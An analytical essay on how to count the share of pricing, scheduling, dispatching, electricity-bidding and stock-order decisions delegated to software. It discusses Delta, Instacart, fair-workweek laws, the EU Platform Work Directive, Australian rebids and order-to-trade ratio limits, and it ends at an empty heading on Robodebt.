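Delta Air Lines has given investors figures that look like a delegated share. The airline has been testing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose AI recommends fares. According to AirlineGeeks' *Senators Press Delta For Details On AI-Guided Ticket Pricing*, Fetcherr's tools priced about 1% of Delta's network in November 2024. In July 2025 Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said the domestic figure was about 3% and the goal was 20% by the end of the year.

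Accounts of his remarks differ on the denominator. Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy* gives 3% of the domestic network, and AirlineGeeks 3% of domestic flights. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2025) gives 3% of domestic flights but a goal of 20% of the network. A November 2025 letter from the Office of Representative Chuy García (2025) describes the goal as 20% of domestic ticket pricing, and eventually all of Delta's pricing.

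These quantities could be very different. Suppose an airline with 1,000 routes uses such software on 30 of them, or 3%. If those routes are busy and carry 10% of its passengers, the software prices 10% of its tickets. If the software changes fares on each of its routes ten times a day and analysts change fares on each of the others once, the software makes 300 of the day's 1,270 changes, or 24%. If an analyst approves every change, the airline could say that the software makes none of the decisions.

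Delta's defence comes close to that last position. In a letter posted on the website of the Office of Senator Mark Warner, three senators had written to the airline about fares that might rise to each customer's personal "pain point". In its reply of 31 July 2025, Delta (2025) denied that it had ever used, tested or planned individualized prices based on personal data. It called the software a "decision-support tool" that works with aggregated data, and said that analysts oversee and fine-tune its recommendations. Delta also wrote that it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any given time and files them several times a day. Analysts could not examine that many fares one by one, so they presumably set limits and look at the exceptions.

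The letter also says that airlines have used pricing systems for more than three decades, so people were not setting fares on the other 97% by hand. The 3% measured how far one supplier's software had spread. The share of pricing Delta delegated to software could have been much higher than that even before Fetcherr arrived.

Unlike a share of decisions, a share of the network has the advantage of staying the same when the software changes fares more often. For the same reason, it cannot show how many pricing decisions the software has added.

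After Delta replied, Senator Ruben Gallego's office welcomed the use of aggregated data, if that was what Delta was doing, but accused the airline of telling investors one thing and the public another. García's office complained that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions. All these statements were made before the end of 2025, so they don't show whether Delta reached 20%.

### Price tests on Instacart

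Delta denied treating customers differently. Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, acknowledged doing so but said it chose the customers at random. The evidence comes from *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied usable data, from five tests at Safeway and Target stores.

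About 74% of the products had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where a product's price varied, the average gap between the lowest and highest was 13%, and whole baskets varied by about 7%. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, but showing that the price differences existed hardly requires one.

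The study's best-known figure, about $1,200 a year, needs more caution. It comes from applying the 7% gap to Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries. A household would lose that much only if it kept landing in an expensive group while others kept landing in a cheap one. Instacart said it assigned customers to groups at random by product category and location, and the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or previous use of the platform. If the groups changed often enough, much of the difference would average out.

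Shoppers at each store fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price list. Nearly all the shoppers at a Target in Saint Paul belonged to one of seven groups, and some stores had only four. The 193 shoppers saw roughly 3,700 prices in total, but if each store had four to seven lists, those prices came from only 20 to 35 lists. Because shoppers were assigned at random, neither a person nor a machine judged that a particular shopper should pay $4.79 for eggs, which makes it even harder to count the decisions.

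It was also unclear whose decisions these were. Instacart said retailers set and control their prices on its platform. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge whose size it had been testing. An inspector who calculated Target's delegated share from Target's own records would have missed these prices.

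On 22 December 2025 Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests and that retailers could no longer run them with Eversight, the pricing software it had bought in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that the tests were supposed to show grocers and other retailers what customers would pay. Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had questioned the company about Eversight. The episode supports the brand-image explanation for uniform prices, because software had made it cheap to vary prices but the company stopped when customers found out and objected.

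### Rules about personal data

American regulators and legislators have focused on prices based on personal data, a practice critics call surveillance pricing. Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing And Dynamic Pricing* (2026) distinguishes this from dynamic pricing, which responds to general conditions such as demand, season or time of day and is usually lawful. None of the new rules limits the share of prices that software may set.

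New York began by requiring disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, many companies must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative objects that shoppers can't learn from the notice which data the company used, whether the data raised or lowered the price, or what they can do about it.

The FTC has also moved towards disclosure. In 2024 it ordered eight companies to supply information about surveillance pricing, and on 19 August 2026 it proposed an enforcement policy. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* explains that the FTC does not claim the power to ban all personalized pricing. Under the proposal, a business should disclose that a price depends on personal data if consumers would reasonably expect it not to. It should also disclose the basis for the personalization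 and the types of data involved. The FTC's examples include a grocer that charges a household more for milk because data indicate that several children live there, and a hotel that charges a guest more because it knows the guest is travelling to a funeral. Mondaq's *(I Always Feel Like) Somebody's Watching Me* (2026) reports that a vague notice, such as one calling a price "specially selected", would probably be insufficient.

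Several states have gone further. Maryland passed the first ban in April 2026, and it has applied to food retailers since 1 October, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing: What Businesses Need To Know* (2026). That article describes Connecticut's law, which took effect the same day, as a disclosure requirement, while Mondaq's article on dynamic pricing counts it as a ban for groceries. New York's legislature passed a ban in June that left electronic shelf labels legal, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The governor had not yet signed the bill when its sponsors wrote their article about ZipRecruiter. New York's City Council has also voted 44 to 5 for a ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate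 Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

New Jersey's governor signed a ban on individualized pricing of groceries on 23 July 2026, and it takes effect in August 2027. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* (2026), the ban's definition includes prices that an automated system only recommends based on personal data. A grocer therefore could not avoid the ban by having an employee approve each recommendation, even though that approval might reduce the share of its pricing decisions counted as delegated to zero.

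New Jersey's penalties run up to $50,000 per violation, so the size of a fine could still depend on whether a violation is a pricing policy or each price that comes from it. But a grocer that charges an unlawful price breaks the law either way, and making more decisions of other kinds does not change that.

### One retailer under two units of count

Suppose an online grocer's staff set a list price for each of 10,000 products every month. Its managers then approve a policy that lets software adjust each list price by up to 10% for each shopper. In a month, 100,000 shoppers each see 100 products, so the software calculates ten million prices. The staff still set all 10,000 list prices.

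| What counts as one decision | Human decisions | Software decisions | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each list price or policy, credited to the people who approved it | 10,001 | 0 | 0% |
| Each list price or policy, with the new policy credited to the software | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Each price that someone or something works out separately | 10,000 | 10 million | 99.9% |
| Each price that a shopper sees | 0 | 10 million | 100% |

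The unit also determines whether the software has added decisions or displaced them. If only separately worked-out prices count, the software has added ten million decisions and taken none from the staff. If every price a shopper sees counts, the staff used to make ten million decisions a month, because shoppers saw their list prices that many times. The software has then displaced all ten million, and the denominator hasn't grown.

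If the whole pricing policy counted as one decision, a 50% cap would have no effect, and the grocer could personalize every price, even adding surcharges for families or the sick. If each separately calculated price counted as a decision, the software could set only 10,000 prices a month, enough to personalize the prices that 100 of the 100,000 shoppers see.

The grocer could also comply by having the software draw up one alternative price list, showing it to half of its shoppers and showing the staff's list to the rest. The software would then set 10,000 of the 20,000 prices, exactly 50%, but 50,000 people may still pay more than their neighbours for the same basket. Broader groups aren't reliably better for customers either. In some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, restricting the data that ZipRecruiter could use made the groups coarser but left customers with less surplus than full personalization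 did.

The staff could also approve the list prices every day instead of every month. That would bring their count to 300,000 in a 30-day month and allow the software to personalize another 290,000 prices, even if the staff never changed a list price.

The cap would count an end-of-day discount on bread the same as a surcharge on milk for a household with several children. The FTC's proposed policy would require the grocer to disclose the surcharge, and New Jersey's law will forbid the surcharge even if software sets only one price in a thousand.

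## Continuous rescheduling of work and electricity

Rescheduling multiplies decisions over time rather than across customers, as individualized pricing does, because software remakes the same decision every few minutes. A shop manager who plans by hand writes a rota once a week, and an electricity generator can settle most of its offers a day ahead. Software can redo either plan whenever staffing, demand or the weather changes.

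### A rota recalculated every five minutes

Suppose a manager writes a weekly rota for 50 workers with five shifts each, or 250 assignments. The shop then installs software that recalculates the next seven days of shifts every five minutes during a 12-hour trading day. The software runs 1,008 times a week and goes through 250 assignments each time, so it produces 252,000 assignments. Only 20 of them move a shift. The rest repeat the existing plan. If the manager still writes the original rota, the delegated share could be any of these:

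| What counts as a software decision | Software decisions per week | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|
| Each shift it moves | 20 | 7.4% |
| Each recalculation | 1,008 | 80.1% |
| Each assignment in each recalculation | 252,000 | 99.9% |

Running the software every ten minutes instead would halve the last two counts, even if it still moved the same 20 shifts.

A recalculation that confirms the plan could be called a null decision. One reason to count it is that changing nothing can be a mistake, as it can be when a platform leaves a post up. A schedule may need to change, for example, if snow has closed the roads before the morning shift. But managers also confirm plans all day, whenever they look at the shop floor and decide to leave things as they are. Nobody logs those decisions, so counting only the software's confirmations would inflate the software's share of decisions.

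A compromise would be to count a confirmation only when new information could have changed the plan. If a worker calls in sick at 9:03, the 9:05 recalculation would count even if the software found no replacement, but the 9:10 run would not if nothing else had happened. This rule works less well for software that takes in sales figures continuously, because it always has new information.

Counting only changes understates the effect of rescheduling on workers. At most 20 of the 50 workers had a shift moved that week, but all 50 had to allow for the possibility. A worker whose shift may move at any time can't safely book a doctor's appointment or take a second job, and counting decisions of any kind doesn't measure that burden.

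### Paying for late changes

Oregon and several American cities, including Seattle, New York and Chicago, have passed fair-workweek laws to address this uncertainty. The laws generally require large employers in sectors such as retail and fast food to publish schedules in advance and to pay workers extra for later changes.

Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance took effect in July 2017. It covers retail and food-service companies with at least 500 employees worldwide, which must post schedules 14 days ahead. An employer that adds hours after posting, or moves a shift without shortening it, owes the worker an extra hour's pay, and one that cuts hours owes half the pay for the hours lost. Changes the worker requests are exempt.

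In Agrawal and colleagues' model of rules and decisions, this payment adds to λ, the cost of deciding. If software can move a shift for a few cents, the move is worthwhile even when it gains the employer only a dollar. If the employer must also pay the worker for an hour at $20, the move has to gain more than $20. In the rota example, the employer would pay $400 for the 20 late moves and nothing for the 251,980 confirmations.

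The employer owes the same amount whether a manager or a program makes the change, so it can't reduce the bill by having a person sign off. It also can't become entitled to more machine changes by making more human ones, as it could under a cap on the share of changes made by machines.

Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, evaluated Seattle's law by surveying service workers in Seattle and in comparison cities before and after it took effect. They used the change in the comparison cities to estimate what would have happened in Seattle without the law. Schedules in Seattle became more predictable, and workers reported better sleep, greater well-being and more economic security. The outcomes are self-reported. Because the law introduced the notice period and a right to rest between shifts along with the charge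 to employers for changing schedules, the study supports the law as a whole but can't isolate the effect of the charge.

### Matching drivers to jobs

On many platforms, software assigns each job to a driver or courier after the customer orders, and there is no rota for it to revise. A traditional taxi dispatcher took each call and radioed the job to a driver, usually making one assignment per trip.

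*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American ride-hailing company Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. For each request, the software can match the rider with a driver, wait for a better match, or reject the request. Every few seconds it gathers all unmatched riders and available drivers into a batch. It scores each possible pair by how good the match would be, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each rider and driver at most once.

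Their example shows why waiting can be worthwhile. At 6:00 a rider requests a car when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending B to the first rider immediately makes the total pickup time 12 minutes. Waiting, then sending A to the first rider and B to the second, reduces it to eight.

Lyft later added a learning system that estimates drivers' future earnings and uses those estimates to adjust the weights. The company estimated from experiments in most of its markets that the system let drivers serve millions more riders a year and added over $30 million to annual revenue.

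In this design, the software compares waiting with its other options, so a null decision is a real choice. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Vehicle Dispatching in Dynamic Car-Hailing* (2021) explains that riders left over from one batch go into the next. Frequent recalculation can also improve the service. *A Four-stage Heuristic Algorithm for Solving On-demand Meal Delivery Routing Problem* (2022) found in tests that average delivery times were shorter when its algorithm ran more often.

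Data from the Chinese delivery platform Meituan suggest how many null decisions there could be. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025) reports about 200 orders a minute at lunchtime, and an average wait of about four minutes before the platform first offers an order to a courier. If that average also holds at lunch, about 800 orders are waiting at any moment. Software that reconsidered all of them every ten seconds would consider the average order 24 times, deciding 23 times to wait and once to offer it.

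The driver may also make a decision. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, sends each selected order to a driver, who decides whether to answer. Either the driver or the passenger can still cancel afterwards. If each offer counts as a machine decision and each answer as a human one, the delegated share is 50%. If the 23 waits from the Meituan example also count as machine decisions, the share rises to 24 out of 25, or 96%.

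*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) describes Chinese couriers who cannot reject the orders an algorithm assigns them. Taking away a courier's right to refuse removes a human decision from every job. This raises the algorithm's share of decisions from 50% to 100% if waits don't count as decisions, but only from 96% to 100% if they do.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

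The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) lets platforms assign jobs by software but requires people to supervise the results. The EU institutions say the directive should improve protection for more than 28 million platform workers, according to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*.

Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate at least every two years how individual automated decisions affect workers. They must also have enough staff to do this, with the training and authority to override the software. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other that does equivalent harm. These are reserved decisions, which a rule requires people to make regardless of what machines can do. Article 11 adds a right to an explanation and to human review, with a reply due within two weeks.

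The phrase about equivalent harm matters because null decisions can add up. If a driver is online for 40 hours a week and the software matches every five seconds, it can pass over the driver 28,800 times. None of those decisions closes the account, but a driver who gets no jobs all week is in much the same position as one whose account is suspended. A regulator would have to look at the whole pattern to see this. It is not yet clear whether courts will treat such a pattern as a decision of equivalent harm.

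Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are unlikely to be ready. In August 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft act but expected its key provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill.

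The directive also provides for a presumption that platform workers are employees. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that negotiators could not agree on EU-wide criteria for this and left the details largely to the member states. Protection may therefore differ between countries even after all of them have passed laws.

### Seventy-three million rebids

Lyft and Meituan don't publish how often their software reconsiders a job, but Australia's electricity regulator publishes how often generators revise their offers. In the National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, generators and batteries offer power at different prices, and the market operator calls on the cheapest suitable offers.

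*Rebids*, an explainer from the Australian market-analysis site WattClarity, describes the timetable. By 12:30 p.m. each unit must submit an offer for the following day that fixes its ten price bands. The unit can then move quantities between those bands until shortly before dispatch, and each revision is called a rebid. For example, a battery that had offered to discharge at $80 per megawatt-hour could move that energy into its $300 band if the forecast evening price rose.

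On 1 October 2021 the market began settling payments every five minutes instead of every half-hour, which made it more worthwhile to react quickly. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) gives the counts before and after:

| Bids submitted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial offers | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Rebids | 5.4 million | 73 million |
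| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 million | 49 million |
| All bids from newer technologies, such as batteries, wind and solar | 3.7 million | 72 million |
| All bids from older technologies, such as coal, gas and hydro | 3.1 million | 7.7 million |

The rise in registered generating units, from 295 to 420, explains little of the increase. At the 2020 rate of about 23,000 bids per unit, 420 units would have submitted fewer than 10 million bids, not 79 million. The regulator calls batteries the largest driver. A battery's stored energy changes constantly, and so does the value of keeping it for later. Batteries also sell several services at once. Of the 2025 bids, 68 million were for services that keep the grid's frequency steady and 12 million were for energy.

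These totals also depend on the unit counted. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) says that its bidding software can send an update every five minutes covering every remaining interval the operator is planning for. An update for the next 12 hours covers 144 intervals and can change the quantities in ten price bands for each, so one rebid could contain 1,440 choices. If the software checks a battery and leaves its offer unchanged, the count doesn't include that check.

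All this activity may not earn the batteries' owners much. *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025), an analysis by the data company Modo Energy, found that batteries that rebid more often did not capture more of the available revenue, and attributed good results to accurate forecasts. But the operator also learns from rebids how much power a battery can physically supply, which is useful even when the owner earns no extra revenue.

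### What human traders still decide

Software now makes the vast majority of rebids for renewables and batteries, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin calls a bid automated if an algorithm sets at least one part of it, such as its timing or price, with little or no human intervention. A bid can therefore count as automated even if a trader chose its prices.

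The regulator sorts bids by technology, not by who made them, so its figures don't directly measure whether human traders now make fewer decisions. As a rough calculation, suppose people made all the bids for older technologies and software made all the rest. The share of bids delegated to software would then have risen from 54% in 2020 to 90% in 2025, while human bids would have more than doubled, from 3.1 million to 7.7 million.

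That probably overstates the human contribution, since older plants can use bidding software too. In October 2021, McArdle estimated in *The rise of the auto-bidder* that very roughly 35% of all units already used such software. The pattern also looks different in the energy market alone, where coal, gas and hydro plants together submitted fewer bids in 2025 than in 2021, while batteries' share of bids rose from 29% to 73%. Human traders' share of bids has almost certainly shrunk, but the published counts don't show whether the number they make has risen or fallen.

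Fluence argues that counting bids misses what traders do now. It says that each market participant has at least one trader on shift around the clock, and that traders set the software's price range, risk limits and constraints. They can also enter bids by hand. Often a trader changes one setting and the software submits the rebids. Fluence sells the software and was arguing against a proposal to label automated bids, so it had reason to stress human control.

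Fluence says that on several days with extreme prices in June 2025, many battery units rebid less often than usual and used unusually restricted price bands, which it takes as a sign that traders had stepped in. If so, people were most involved when the stakes were highest and rebids were fewest. An annual delegated share would give those days less weight than calm ones, although weighting the share by money would correct for some of this.

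The count is also a poor measure of how many independent parties are deciding. The regulator warns that competitors using the same supplier's AI could bid as a block, even if they don't intend to collude. Fluence replies that its system must follow each customer's strategy and physical limits, and that such collusion is not happening. Either way, millions of extra bids could come from a few bidding programs.

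A 50% cap would be very hard to meet in this market. Even if people made all 7.7 million bids for older technologies, software could make only another 7.7 million, so it would have to drop about 64 million of its 72 million bids for newer ones. Many batteries would then have out-of-date offers in the market, although the rules require participants to be able to deliver what they bid. A company that owned only batteries could instead have the trader on shift confirm every other update, but the trader would then have less attention for the settings that determine the updates.

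In March 2026 the Australian Energy Regulator's *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) proposed a more direct measure, adding the letters "AB" to the reason code of each automated rebid. Fluence predicted that many participants would label every rebid, since most use some automation. The regulator later postponed the revision because a related market reform had stalled.

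Its non-binding August bulletin calls for companies to keep appropriate oversight of their bidding software. It treats automated bids as riskier if they go straight to the market operator and the company cannot verify or adjust them, but it doesn't call for a person to approve each bid. It also suggests recording the triggers and thresholds behind automated rebids, which would help an investigator tell which part of a bid a person had chosen.

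The March paper also asked how batteries could submit fewer rebids, since several can arrive within one five-minute interval. The energy company Iberdrola's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) suggested a maximum of two per unit in each interval. Unlike the ratio limits that regulators have tried on stock exchanges, this limit would not depend on how many other messages a participant sent. It would still allow each unit 576 rebids a day. The average unit submitted about 518 bids a day in 2025, counting energy and frequency services together, so the limit would mainly affect sudden bursts and the busiest batteries.

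## Stock-exchange orders: a ratio limit that regulators tried

Electronic traders on stock exchanges revise their offers much as Australia's batteries do, and they started earlier. Regulators in several countries responded by limiting how many orders a trader may send for each trade it completes. Software usually produces both the orders and the trades, so this ratio doesn't measure how much people decide. But like a cap on the delegated share, the limit ties something easy to produce to something harder to produce. Researchers have measured how traders responded to it.

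### Why traders revise their orders so often

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. It waits in the exchange's order book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. Market makers are traders who offer to buy and sell at the same time. Suppose one offers to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, hoping to earn the two-cent difference. If news then raises the share's value to $10.05, the first trader to react can buy at $10.01, and the market maker loses four cents. To avoid the loss, the market maker must cancel the old offer and post a higher one before anyone accepts.

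News, trades and price changes in related shares can make a quote out of date, so a market maker may revise it hundreds of times before anyone trades on it. People could never revise quotes this often for every share. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite research showing that human market makers spread their attention unevenly and updated some quotes less often than they should have. Software can reconsider every quote whenever anything changes, so most of its revisions are added decisions.

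Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, cite an average of about 5 million trades and quotes a day in the United States in 2000, and up to 5 million a second at peak times by autumn 2012. Comparing an average day with a peak second exaggerates the growth, but the full-day total still reached almost 2.3 billion on 8 August 2011, an exceptionally busy day around the downgrade of the US credit rating.

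Messages also grew relative to trades. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas count every new order, change and cancellation on India's National Stock Exchange as a message. They found about 26 messages per trade in mid-2009 and 69 in spring 2012 for futures on individual shares, which are contracts to trade the share later at a price agreed now. For the shares themselves, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 6.3. The 2009 and 2012 samples contain different companies, so the increases are approximate. The figures are more than a decade old, and today's ratios could be very different.

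Regulators suspected that some of this traffic was abusive. A trader can flood an exchange with orders to slow down its rivals, or post large offers it never intends to honour so that others misjudge demand. The exchanges worried more about badly written programs using up computer capacity. But a trader can have a high ratio without causing either problem. Friederich and Payne cite Nordic market data showing that market makers sent over 80% of the orders from high-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest software. A limit aimed at manipulation would therefore mostly affect market makers.

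### The European formula

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, requires trading venues to have systems that limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 had already required traders there to keep orders and trades in reasonable proportion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) sets out how venues must calculate the EU ratio for each member and each financial instrument, at least once per trading session:

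- By number: (total number of orders / total number of transactions) − 1
- By volume: (total volume of orders / total volume of transactions) − 1

A trader who sends one order and trades it in full has a ratio of zero. Almost any message counts as an order. A new limit order counts as one, cancelling it counts as another, and changing it counts as two, a cancellation and a new order. A market maker's two-sided quote counts as two, and each change to it counts as four. A market maker who posts a quote, changes it 50 times and withdraws it is counted as sending 204 orders. With four transactions, the ratio by number is 204/4 − 1, or 50.

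The number of orders counted depends on whose software changes the price. Traders can use a pegged order, which the exchange reprices as the best available price moves. It counts as one order however many times the exchange reprices it. If the trader's own software made the same changes to an ordinary limit order, each change would count as two orders.

A trader exceeds the limit if either ratio is too high, which closes some loopholes. Suppose a trader enters 505 orders for 1,000 shares each, cancels 495 and trades the other ten in full. That makes 1,000 order messages and ten transactions. The table shows three ways to lower the ratios while still trading 10,000 shares. It counts cancellations in both the number and the volume of orders.

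| What the trader does | Order messages | Transactions | Ratio by number | Ratio by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Splits each order that trades into ten small ones | 1,090 | 100 | 9.9 | 99 |
| Makes the cancelled orders a tenth of the size | 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Does both | 1,090 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Splitting one trade into several inflates the trade count, just as recording one human decision as three approvals inflates the count of human decisions. Splitting doesn't lower the volume ratio, but a trader who also makes its cancelled orders smaller can lower both the count ratio and the volume ratio by nine-tenths while sending more messages than before.

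The regulation leaves each venue to choose its own maximum. *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, a 2012 study from the UK Government Office for Science, reports little agreement on the right number. A committee of the European Parliament had suggested a fee above 250 orders per trade, while the Italian exchange and two American ones had settled on 100. Most exchanges that responded to an EU consultation thought a limit impractical because it would be hard to prescribe one ratio for every instrument. Some investors doubted that exchanges had any incentive to really restrict their fastest customers.

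Even the stricter limit of 100 unexecuted orders per transaction allows 99% of orders to go unexecuted, if each transaction uses up one order. Unlike a daily limit, a monthly limit lets a firm offset a burst of orders with quieter days.

The EU amended MiFID II in 2024. The legal database Better Regulation lists the European Commission's ratio regulation as applicable, with no known changes, but the entry is undated and may not reflect the latest amendments. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, according to *MiFID RTS 9* in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook.

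### What traders did when orders cost money

Most evidence on ratio limits comes from charges that exchanges and regulators introduced before the EU rule applied. Friederich and Payne studied Italy, Malinova and colleagues studied Canada, and Aggarwal and colleagues studied two charges in India. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017) studied the Oslo Stock Exchange in Norway in *Throttling hyperactive robots*. All four studies examined liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price. Two common measures of liquidity are the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling, and depth, the quantity on offer near those prices.

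| Market and start date | What the charge applied to | Orders afterwards | Liquidity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | High ratios, counting all orders for share derivatives | Ratio fell by about 4 from 26 | Spreads narrower, depth up 14–15% |
| Italy, April 2012 | More than 100 orders per trade in a day | Average ratio fell from 30–200 to 10 or less | Spreads unchanged, depth down 20–30% |
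| Canada, April 2012 | Every message | Messages fell by about 30% | Spreads 9% wider |
| India, July 2012 | High ratios, counting only automated orders well away from the last price | No measurable change in the ratio | Little change |
| Norway, September 2012 | More than 70 orders per trade in a month, with exemptions | Ratios fell | Largely unchanged |

Italy's exchange charged one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, with higher rates above 500 and 1,000. No firm could owe more than €1,000 a day. A firm that made 1,000 trades and entered 150,000 orders in a day would owe €500 for the 50,000 excess orders. It could avoid the charge by sending 50,000 fewer orders or by making 500 more trades. Each extra trade would save it a euro, so even a slightly unprofitable trade could be worth making. If it still made only 1,000 trades, it would reach the €1,000 cap at 200,000 orders, and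 any further orders that day would be free.

There is little sign that Italian firms made extra trades to lower their ratios. Friederich and Payne found that trades in Italian shares fell by around 10% relative to similar shares elsewhere in the eurozone. A trade needs another party and puts money at risk. An employee can approve a machine's decision without either, so firms could probably inflate the count of human decisions under a delegation cap more easily.

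The Italian charge raised almost no money because the firms it targeted quickly changed their behaviour. Before it began, only seven of perhaps 90 firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and one of them averaged 1,947. Friederich and Payne doubt that a maximum charge of €1,000 a day can explain such a large response. They suspect that the few firms affected feared tougher measures from CONSOB, the Italian regulator that had asked for the charge.

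The fall in depth suggests that the charge also discouraged useful offers. When market makers can't revise their offers as freely, they may protect themselves by offering less. Total depth across competing venues also fell, even though the charge applied only on the main exchange, so traders had not simply moved their offers elsewhere. Prices also moved about 45% more after trades than they had before the charge.

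Those results cover two months on either side of the change. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, examined the longer period from 2011 to 2013. The later journal version reports that the charge had no meaningful impact. The early loss of liquidity may have faded, or it may have been too small to distinguish from everything else that affected Italian shares over those three years.

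Canada's regulator, IIROC, had recovered the cost of supervising the market through charges on trades, and in April 2012 it added a charge for every message. Unlike under a ratio limit, a trader could not offset extra messages by trading more. According to Malinova and colleagues, a message cost about $0.00022 that month and a trade about $0.055. They classified 94 of 3,516 trader identifiers as message-intensive, and these sent roughly four-fifths of all messages. In February, the average message-intensive identifier had sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day. At April's rates, the messages would have cost $55 a day and the trades $275.

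Traders did not know in advance how small the charge would be, which may explain how it could cut messages by 30%. IIROC divided its costs according to each trader's share of all messages, so a trader's bill depended on what everyone else did. If the other heavy users had left, those who stayed could have faced very high charges. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also found that messages fell after the change, by about 20% among high-frequency traders.

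After spreads widened, institutions trading large amounts paid more when they accepted someone else's offer, while small investors saw no significant change. But small investors' own limit orders did worse, because the price more often moved against them after a trade. Malinova and colleagues compared Canadian shares in March and April without a comparison market, so another change in April could have contributed. However, they cite a later study that found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months.

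India's first charge had the opposite effect on liquidity. The National Stock Exchange introduced it because some members were slowing the system for everyone else by sending many orders that rarely led to trades. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the ratio of orders to trades fell mainly among traders who were neither institutions nor firms trading on their own account. Market makers then lost less to better-informed or faster traders and offered better prices.

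The charge in Canada drove away messages that kept useful offers up to date, while the one in India seems to have removed orders that got in the way. The ratio counts both kinds the same, so a fall in it doesn't show whether the market has improved. India's charge applied only to derivatives, such as futures, and some of the activity moved to the underlying shares, where the ratio rose from 1.3 to about 1.6.

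### Exemptions

The Oslo exchange tried to spare useful orders by not counting any that stayed in the book for more than a second or improved on the best available price. Jørgensen and colleagues think this design explains why liquidity held up. Members with very high ratios in May 2012, when the exchange announced the charge, had much lower ones in September, when it took effect. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because extreme months tend not to repeat.

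India's second charge shows how exemptions can also weaken a limit. The market regulator, SEBI, ordered it in 2012 because of concern about automated trading. The charge covered only automated orders priced more than 1% from the last trade, and it exempted market makers. The proportion of orders outside that band then fell by 13 percentage points compared with similar shares, but the overall ratio did not measurably fall. Traders had apparently moved their orders inside the band instead of sending fewer.

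A cap on the delegated share could produce similar movement. If the cap exempted routine spam removals, for example, a platform would have a reason to classify more posts as spam.

SEBI has since widened the exemptions. Its *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) exempts automated orders from designated market makers when they are making a market. The circular also changed the exempt price band for equity options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The band had been 0.75% on either side of the option's last price, according to a notice from MSE, a smaller Indian exchange, also titled *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026). Since 6 April 2026 it has been 40% or 20 rupees, whichever is larger. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, orders between 60 and 140 rupees are now exempt, compared with 99.25 to 100.75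 before. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, the band includes every price up to 30.

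## Robodebt: automated debt notices that staff would not have sent

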